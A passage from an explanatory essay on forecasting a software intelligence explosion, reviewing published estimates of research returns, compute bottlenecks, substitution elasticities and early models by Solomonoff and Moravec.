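The hypothetical laboratory's growth slows if r is 0.8 and becomes explosive if r is 1.2. No laboratory's research staff yet consists entirely of AI copies, so forecasters estimate r from years when people did nearly all the research.

### Reading r from past growth

In steady growth, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. If a field's research effort doubles every year while its software becomes four times as efficient, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research, and r is 2. In general,

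r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, makes this calculation for today's AI companies in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He estimates that software efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86. These are continuous rates, so efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year, and staff by about 2.4. The result is

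r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research then makes software about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling that would keep growth exponential.

The shortcut works only if both quantities have grown steadily and the extra labour has exactly offset the extra difficulty. If laboratories suddenly start hiring faster, software growth takes years to catch up, and the ratio is too low in the meantime.

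Suppose the true r is 1.2, λ is 0.5, and staff growth jumps from 0.40 to 0.86 a year. Software efficiency was growing at 0.48 a year and will eventually grow at 1.03. Just after the jump, the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 0.56. Three years later it is only 0.91, so a forecaster who used it to estimate r would wrongly conclude that the software loop could not accelerate. If staff growth slowed instead, the ratio would overestimate r.

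Real laboratories may be in this position, because their staff has grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The periods for staff growth and efficiency also differ, which Tadepalli lists among the paper's limitations. He measures staff growth from late 2022, but half the weight in his efficiency figure falls on data from April 2024 to November 2025.

### The published estimates

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess at 0.83. Chess has unusually good data on results because chess programs' ratings show progress year by year, whereas in most fields researchers have only an average growth rate. But chess programs are very different from the systems that AI laboratories build, so even a precise estimate for chess may not apply to those systems.

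Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by counting the papers published on a topic each year, then fitted Jones's equation to the result. This method misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and drew heavily on work in computer vision. Earlier fits of this kind also gave values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right when the separate values are wrong.

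| Estimate | Field | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | Ratings of chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI and other software | Efficiency growth compared with growth in researchers, plus judgement | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Earlier estimates, adjusted for fixed experiment computing | 1.2 (2.4 before the adjustment) | 0.4–3.6 |
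| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Staff numbers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 includes a discount for the fixed amount of computing available for experiments. Without that discount, their estimate is 2.4, which is comparable with the others and is the highest central estimate in the table.

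Eth and Davidson began with an estimate that r is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They also looked at algorithms of every kind, and found that the typical one became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computing graduates grew by about 7 percent. This suggests an r of about 4, a result they advised treating with particular caution. They then argued that counting improvements made after the main training run and methods that let models run faster might up to double r, and that it might perhaps double again because software research also produces new abilities. Their range of 1 to 4 therefore depends heavily on judgement. They lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory whose hardware stays constant.

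### How fast software improves

Researchers measure gains in software efficiency by how much less computing is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Some measure the computing used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Others include post-training or measure inference instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

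| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Reported by | r if staff grows at 0.86 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Eth and Davidson | 0.6 |
| Pretraining to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | Cunningham and colleagues | 1.1 |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | Tadepalli | 1.2 |
| Inference at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | Tadepalli | 1.4 |
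| All training, including post-training | 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.7 |

The last column uses the same staff growth in every row, although staff grew at different rates in earlier years. It shows only how much r depends on which efficiency measure is used. Because r is a ratio of continuous growth rates, going from a threefold to a tenfold yearly efficiency gain roughly doubles r.

Inference efficiency is the right measure for counting copies because it determines how many the chips can run. Ho and Whitfill point out that training efficiency can stand in for it only if the equivalent number of researchers rises in proportion to the effective computing used in training. But there is little evidence on inference efficiency. Tadepalli's figure comes from the prices of a few open models over about a year and a half, and its 90 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. He therefore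 gives it half the weight in his average and divides the rest among three measures based on training.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.3-fold a year of this, and changes in what companies charge also affect the price. Developers can also reduce the computing needed for inference by training a smaller model for longer, or by training it on a larger model's outputs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference computing tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training computing. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not keep increasing its training computing by that much.

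The estimates for training have their own problems, since many come from a line drawn through a handful of models with similar abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth as much computation in training. That would be a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, or about 240-million-fold in a year at the same rate. Epoch AI treats such results as obvious outliers, but they show how little data each line is based on.

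Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. One such model assumed every laboratory's software was equally good at any given time. A critic argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Hardly any public data exist on the computing used in post-training, so every published estimate leaves out some of the gains from it. But developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

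Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models avoids some of these difficulties. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad exam of academic knowledge. The comparison implies that software efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. With staff growing at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, that range gives values of r from 0.8 to 1.9.

### Gains that grow with the scale of computing

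An efficiency gain can be larger for big models than for small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with old and new designs and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same performance. With 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, a modern version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design. With 30 times as much training, it was 26 times as efficient.

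The researchers extrapolated from these small models to the largest training runs and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, most of it from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. All the other changes together contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

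This makes past progress a doubtful guide to a laboratory whose chips are fixed. Between the two training sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as the 0.42 power of training computing. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage would grow about 1.9-fold a year even if nobody invented anything else. A forecaster would record this growth as software progress and credit it to the researchers employed at the time. If training computing stopped growing, this part of software progress would stop too, however many copies the laboratory ran.

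If we left out every gain that depends on scale, efficiency would have grown by only 0.09 a year, which gives an r of about 0.1 with Tadepalli's staff growth. But that calculation assigns no value to the invention of the Transformer. A laboratory that had today's computing but still used LSTMs would gain enormously from discovering the Transformer, without any more chips. With fixed computing, a laboratory can still benefit from new inventions of this kind, but the value of the old ones no longer rises. The returns therefore depend on how often the copies could make such inventions, and two such inventions in eleven years are too few to establish a rate.

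Finding such inventions may take a lot of computing. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues also observe that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in computing.

The experiments have serious limits, though. The largest used about 10^18 operations, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17, so the conclusion about the largest models requires extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training and took their figure for the effect of better training data from other studies instead of testing it.

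Better data may explain much of the progress. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient. The differences between the two designs are too small to plausibly explain that gain alone. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other AI models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took about 3 percent as much computing to train. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the computing that went into the larger model, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to supply it.

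Better data could also help the software loop. Copies can filter text, check answers and write new practice problems without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's article, better data and dependence on scale probably both matter, though even together they may not explain all the measured progress. Its author considers a software explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but does not rule it out.

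### How fast research input grows

Tadepalli's figure for staff growth combines two headcounts. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and staff across a wider group of AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. If companies hired salespeople faster than researchers, their research input grew more slowly than their total headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

Laboratories also use ideas from people they do not employ. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by only about 23 percent a year. Counting all of them as the input raises the r implied by the same efficiency growth from 1.07 to about 4.4. Ho and Whitfill agree that including universities would probably raise r, because the number of academic researchers grows more slowly. They add that outside ideas may be less useful to the laboratories, since people may not know whether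 an academic's method works on the largest models.

Counting employees also leaves out the research done by AI. Tadepalli assumes that this was only a small share of the research in the period he studied. As AI does more, growth in the number of employees understates growth in research input, and dividing by employee growth makes r look too high.

Researchers also need computing for experiments. If they made faster progress partly because they could run more experiments, dividing software efficiency growth by staff growth alone overstates their contribution. Ho and Whitfill therefore combined the two inputs, using figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. Staff grew at 0.85 a year and spending on computing at 1.3, while software efficiency grew at 1.1.

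To weight the inputs, they used each one's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes computing 59 percent of the total. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raised computing's share to about 75 percent. They settled on 67 percent, so research input grew at

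0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

When the research input includes both staff and computing for experiments, r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. With staff alone, it would be 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.29. Including computing therefore moves the estimate from above the threshold to below it, even though the efficiency data are the same. The weights assume that a company's spending on each input reflects how much it contributes, which is true in a competitive market but may not be true of an AI laboratory.

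A fixed supply of chips lowers the returns a second time, because the software loop adds copies but no computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of a third, the number that has to exceed 1 is a third of r. That number falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. With the estimate based on OpenAI's own inputs, it is 0.32.

Davidson and Houlden gave labour a weight of a half, which reduced their figure of 2.4 to 1.2. A weight of a third would have reduced it to 0.8, and their median case would no longer accelerate.

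### How close the data come to an answer

The value of r depends on how efficiency and research input are measured. The table gives r for each combination of four rates of software progress and three measures of research input, before any correction for fixed experiment computing.

| Growth of software efficiency per year | Sector staff (0.21 a year) | Laboratory staff (0.86) | Laboratory staff and experiment computing (1.15) |
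|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (only gains that do not depend on scale) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.92 (Tadepalli's average) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.17 (inference) | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2.30 (Epoch AI's best guess for training) | 11.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The most extreme values are not credible. The top row leaves out the Transformer, and the 11.1 is based on the assumption that the average researcher anywhere in the sector contributes as much to the leading models as one inside a laboratory. Without the top row and the sector column, r lies between about 0.8 and 2.7. The evidence leans towards a value above 1 for how software has responded to all research inputs growing together.

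To assess the software loop, we need to estimate returns with the number of chips held fixed, and most of the evidence suggests that this lowers the estimate. Multiplying by labour's weight, which is between a third and a half, reduces a range of 0.8 to 2.7 to about 0.3 to 1.4. This correction may be too large if copies learn to get more out of each experiment, and it ignores gains in the copies' own ability. It may also be too small, because it does not remove the past gains that came from training larger models. The returns seem slightly more likely to be somewhat below 1 than above it, but the data cannot rule out either.

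Settling the matter would take much more precise data. With laboratory staff growing at 0.86 a year and no correction for experiments, software becomes 2.0 times as efficient each year if r is 0.8, and 2.8 times if r is 1.2. Forecasters would have to distinguish between those two rates, but Epoch AI's interval alone runs from 2 to 50 times a year.

The AI companies could narrow the range of estimates, since they know how efficient their own software is and what they spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They would also test whether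 methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledge that doing this at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing as training one, which very few organisations can afford.

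## What more copies cannot supply

An idea for a better training method is only a guess until somebody trains a model with it, and training takes chips. The copies in the invented laboratory can propose thousands of methods a day, but the laboratory still has the same experiment compute (the computing power it uses to test ideas) as when 1,000 people worked there. How much this limits progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

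Economists describe this with the substitution elasticity, σ. If L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to their levels before automation, research input is

F = [w L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is labour's weight. At σ = 1 the formula turns into L^w × K^(1−w). Research speed is then F^λ, with λ = 0.5 for the laboratory as before.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, labour rises from 1 to 100 and experiment compute stays at 1. At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the bracket is −1, so F is 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. The speed of research is the square root of F, so research becomes 1.4 times as fast. When labour was the only input, the same increase in labour made research ten times as fast.

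| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour | First-year gain in software efficiency at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.83 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 7.3-fold |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling | 15.5-fold |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling | about 2,100-fold |

The last column shows the software loop over a year at r = 1.2. At the same r, efficiency rose 8 trillion-fold when experiments did not matter. Changing the weights has a smaller effect than changing σ. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, the speed-ups at σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 are 1.2, 2.2 and 4.0.

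*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives what a blow-up requires in each range of σ. If σ is above 1, copies can eventually replace experiments, so a blow-up still requires r to exceed 1. The laboratory at σ = 2 still blows up, but after about 26 months instead of 13. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. Forecasters apply this discount when they multiply r by a third or a half. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, and a blow-up requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. If that were true, a fixed human staff would produce a blow-up without any copies.

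### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu looked for σ in the way AI companies respond to prices. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to staff. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use 1.4 times as much computing per researcher if σ is 0.5, and four times as much if σ is 2. In the first case it ends up spending a smaller share of its budget on computing, and in the second a larger share. So σ is the slope in

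ln(research computing per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

The estimate uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, and wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of computing is the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using that year. The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make computing and labour good substitutes.

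Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing, as the second input, with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. They did this because improving the largest models may require experiments close to those models in size, which become more expensive as the models grow. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

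The two answers come from the same spending history but use different prices. Companies put a growing share of their research money into computing while its price fell steeply relative to wages, so by that measure they were substituting computing for researchers' labor. But models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If the relevant price is that of an experiment, companies spent a larger share on computing even as it got more expensive, which means they could not easily do without it.

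Neither estimate is reliable. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ roughly unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second relies on weak data on research computing. Whitfill and Wu had a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for OpenAI in the same year that puts about 90 percent of its research and development computing in experiments and 10 percent in final training runs. An error in the ratio would bias σ only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years.

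The first estimate also drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing computing. The 0.89 figure is below the dividing line and implies a ceiling, which for the invented laboratory would be 18 times its old speed. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

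Better data of the same kind might not settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But if labour and computing have equal weights, doubling labour raises research input by 33 percent at σ = 0.5, 41 percent at σ = 1 and 46 percent at σ = 2. Managers could not guess precisely enough to tell these apart, yet the same three values of σ lead to very different outcomes when labour rises a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues also propose trials that replace human labour with AI labour, which would allow much larger increases.

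### Do experiments set the pace?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the case for a bottleneck before arguing against it. The case is that AI research is an experimental science, and nobody can work out from first principles which methods will succeed. Copies can make better use of the available chips, but only up to a point. After that, each improvement takes more experiments to find than the last, and progress slows.

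Figures from other industries seem to support this. Economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with one estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. At those values, with equal weights and no discount for duplicated work, unlimited labour could make research only 2 to 100 times as fast, or about six times as fast using the manufacturing figure.

Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI. The studies behind them typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. Most of the studies look at short periods, and over longer ones producers find new methods that suit whatever is plentiful, which pushes σ towards 1. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers,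 the median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. That would rule out a ceiling of 1.4 if it is even roughly correct, but the survey was small and the answers were guesses.

The historical record is also evidence against a low σ, at least for raw computing. One critic of the bottleneck argument estimates that the computing available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. If the two inputs had been equally important in 2012 and σ were 0.5, computing would now be so plentiful relative to labour that more of it would be almost worthless. But laboratories spend most of their research budgets on computing. Defending a low σ therefore requires measuring experiments relative to the size of the largest models, as Whitfill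 and Wu's second version does.

The dispute then depends on how large an experiment has to be. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If experiments at that level are good enough, their number grows along with the number of copies, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, whatever σ is. The invented laboratory at σ = 0.5 and r = 1.2 would still start at only 1.4 times its old speed, so its blow-up would take nearly eight years.

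If only near-frontier experiments count, better software does not help, because the frontier moves up with it. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has therefore fallen over ten years, yet software progress has not slowed. This is the best evidence against a σ near zero, but it is weaker than it looks. Part of measured software progress comes from older inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow, which could hide a slowdown in new discoveries.

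Small experiments also understate the value of those inventions. One crux of the debate, according to Josephson, is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

Copies could also choose experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. If the laboratory learned twice as much from every experiment, its speed-up at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.4 to 2.0, while doubling the number of copies would add about a quarter of 1 percent. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. However, the win rate does not measure how much computing the better decisions would save, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

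Catching bugs before a run starts would also save computing, but the gain is limited. If bugs ruin a fifth of all experiments by computing used, removing every bug yields 25 percent more useful experiments, with no further gain available the next year. Outsiders cannot estimate the real share because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, it is unclear what laboratories' experiment computing consists of.

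A laboratory short of experiments could also move chips from its copies to experiments. Suppose half of the invented laboratory's chips run copies and half run experiments. Moving nine-tenths of the copies' chips would leave it with about 11,000 researcher-equivalents and 1.9 times the experiment compute, and at σ = 0.5 its speed-up would rise from 1.4 to 1.8. OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company apparently thinks more AI labour is worth giving up some experiments for, although the share may have been very small to begin with.

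Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It rules out lower values mainly on its author's judgement, rather than on measurements. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds that a ceiling below ten times today's speed seems implausible. If σ is in this range, bottlenecks matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. In the invented laboratory, the same range means that a hundred times the labour speeds research up 2.4 to 3.2 times, rather than ten.

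### When AI can do only part of the research

Experiments may limit progress, and the number of people also limits it until AI can do the researchers' whole job. Tadepalli modelled this stage in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). Like Davidson's critics, he rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one.

Tadepalli divides AI progress into two parts. Efficiency is how much AI labour a fixed set of chips supplies on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People can do any task, and with enough copies around they concentrate on the ones that AI cannot do. If X is the supply of AI labour, L the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do, research capacity is

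R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ applies to research tasks rather than to labour and experiments, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1. If α grows so large that there are fewer copies per automated task than people per remaining task, people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and R equals L + X.

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's AI could not yet do the whole job. The table shows the laboratory's research capacity, in researcher-equivalents, with 1,000 people and σ = 0.5.

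| Supply of AI labour | AI can do 90% of tasks | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55,000 | 87,000 | 101,000 |
| 1 million | 93,000 | 294,000 | 926,000 |
| 10 million | 99,000 | 386,000 | 5 million |

Efficiency alone fails because people still have to do some of the tasks. If AI can still do only 90 percent of them, a hundredfold increase in AI labour less than doubles research capacity, which can never exceed 100,000. The copies finish their part almost at once, but the remaining tenth still depends on 1,000 people.

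Greater capability alone is not enough because it adds no workers. If the supply of AI labour stays at 100,000, learning to do more tasks only spreads the same copies more thinly. Capacity stops growing at 101,000, the total number of people and copies at work. A fixed workforce cannot keep up the pace as improvements get harder to find, even if it can do every task.

When both improve together, capacity goes from 55,000 to 294,000 to 5 million. For growth to keep accelerating, each has to improve fast enough relative to research input. The efficiency returns are simply r, estimated from growth rates as before. The capability returns have a similar formula:

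capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input]

Both have to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how growth behaves in the long run. The factor 1 − σ reflects how a small reduction in the human-only share can raise the ceiling a lot. At σ = 0.5, cutting that share to a tenth raises the ceiling a hundredfold. AI never learns every task in this model, but growth can still explode if the human-only share shrinks quickly enough.

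### Do both conditions hold?

Tadepalli uses his estimate of r, 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52), for the efficiency returns. Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals.

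Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the number of chips were fixed.

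He then needs to know how much research work lies beyond the horizon. In METR's test tasks, the share of working time taken up by tasks longer than a given length falls roughly as that length to the power −1.31. If research work has the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that remained. For σ he uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated it for AI and human researchers. With laboratory staff growing at 0.86 a year, the capability returns are then

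(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

which comes to 3.45 before rounding the inputs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
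| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws that produced an explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, because he says the data on past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

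The step from time horizons to tasks is the weakest part of the capability estimate. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, but choosing which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can write code for a day. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. The figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli included every task longer than one hour, the figure fell to 0.52. That change alone would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. The condition would still hold, but with little room for other errors.

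Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute. If that compute stayed fixed and counted for half of research input, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and experiments, the efficiency returns would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Judging by his interval, fewer than a tenth of the draws would meet that threshold. The 49 percent therefore applies to a case where research needs only human and AI labour.

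### Data and judgement

More copies may also fail to supply the data that models learn from. Forethought replies that a software explosion would not need an ever-growing supply of data, because forecasts of one extrapolate software progress, which by definition means reaching the same capabilities with less computing and less data. The reply is sound for improvements in how models learn. But to the extent that past progress came from better data, as Epoch AI suspects much of it did, the extrapolation holds only if the copies keep finding or making better data at the same pace.

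AI copies could provide some kinds of data more easily than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, whereas AI systems could help design the practice tasks used in post-training. They also expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less with new model designs, where checking takes many. This uneven help makes progress come in spurts. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however much that process improves.

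Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing was the possible limit interviewees raised most often. Eleven mentioned it, and five mentioned data. Some of the eleven saw computing as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

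Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was validation, since a model can easily produce a thousand ideas but may not be able to tell which ten are worth testing. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. A scientist at one of the companies expected this problem to disappear quickly, arguing that once models can reliably rank their own answers, research will no longer have to wait for people.

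These counts show which limits researchers think of, not how tight those limits are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and had one person classify the answers. The interviews also predate the 2026 models, and Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that the gap in judgement has narrowed since then. If the gap closes, the copies will waste fewer experiments but will still need chips to run the useful ones.

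## Adding faster chips, more chips and reinvested income

So far, the hypothetical laboratory has had a fixed set of chips. If its copies can make chips cheaper or faster, or earn money to buy more, the laboratory can run more copies and also has more compute for experiments. The software loop would then no longer lose half to two-thirds of its strength because of too few experiments. But chips take much longer to change than code.

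### Researchers who make computing cheaper

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the fact that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He credited the fall to the world's computer scientists, so he expected the halving time to drop to two years once AI had doubled the size of their community. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

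The number of computer scientists, human and AI, is c, with the human community counted as 1. The amount of computing a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy as much research labour at the starting price as the whole human community supplies. The constant k is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

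Spending never rises in this model, but each dollar buys more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper, and the extra researchers make it cheaper still. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years at R = 1, after 11.1 years at R = 0.1 and after 21.5 years at R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes this take less than five times as long, because the human scientists keep making computing cheaper while the AI community is still small.

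He guessed that by about 2025 the hardware for 10,000 artificial computer scientists would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinite point in about 11 years. He took the infinity to mean that the equations would fail before that date, though he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. In the past this had required radically new technologies, such as transistors and then integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered.

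The series of waits often credited to Solomonoff (two years, one year, six months and so on) is a simplified version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Yudkowsky assumes that the researchers get faster, whereas Solomonoff assumes that there are more of them, so some of their work would be duplicated.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how far such results depend on optimistic assumptions. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. Computing power then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but blows up if computers add knowledge in proportion to their own power. Moravec considered the fixed-factor assumption too generous, since a new idea often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its benefit. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is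 exponential even when computers add the knowledge.

His follow-up note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), explores the territory just above exponential growth. The equation

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)

gives growth whose percentage rate rises for ever without a blow-up. If the logarithm is squared, x becomes infinite at a finite date. A small change in the assumed returns, too small to notice in ordinary data, can therefore decide whether the equation blows up.

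### Chip progress has needed ever more researchers

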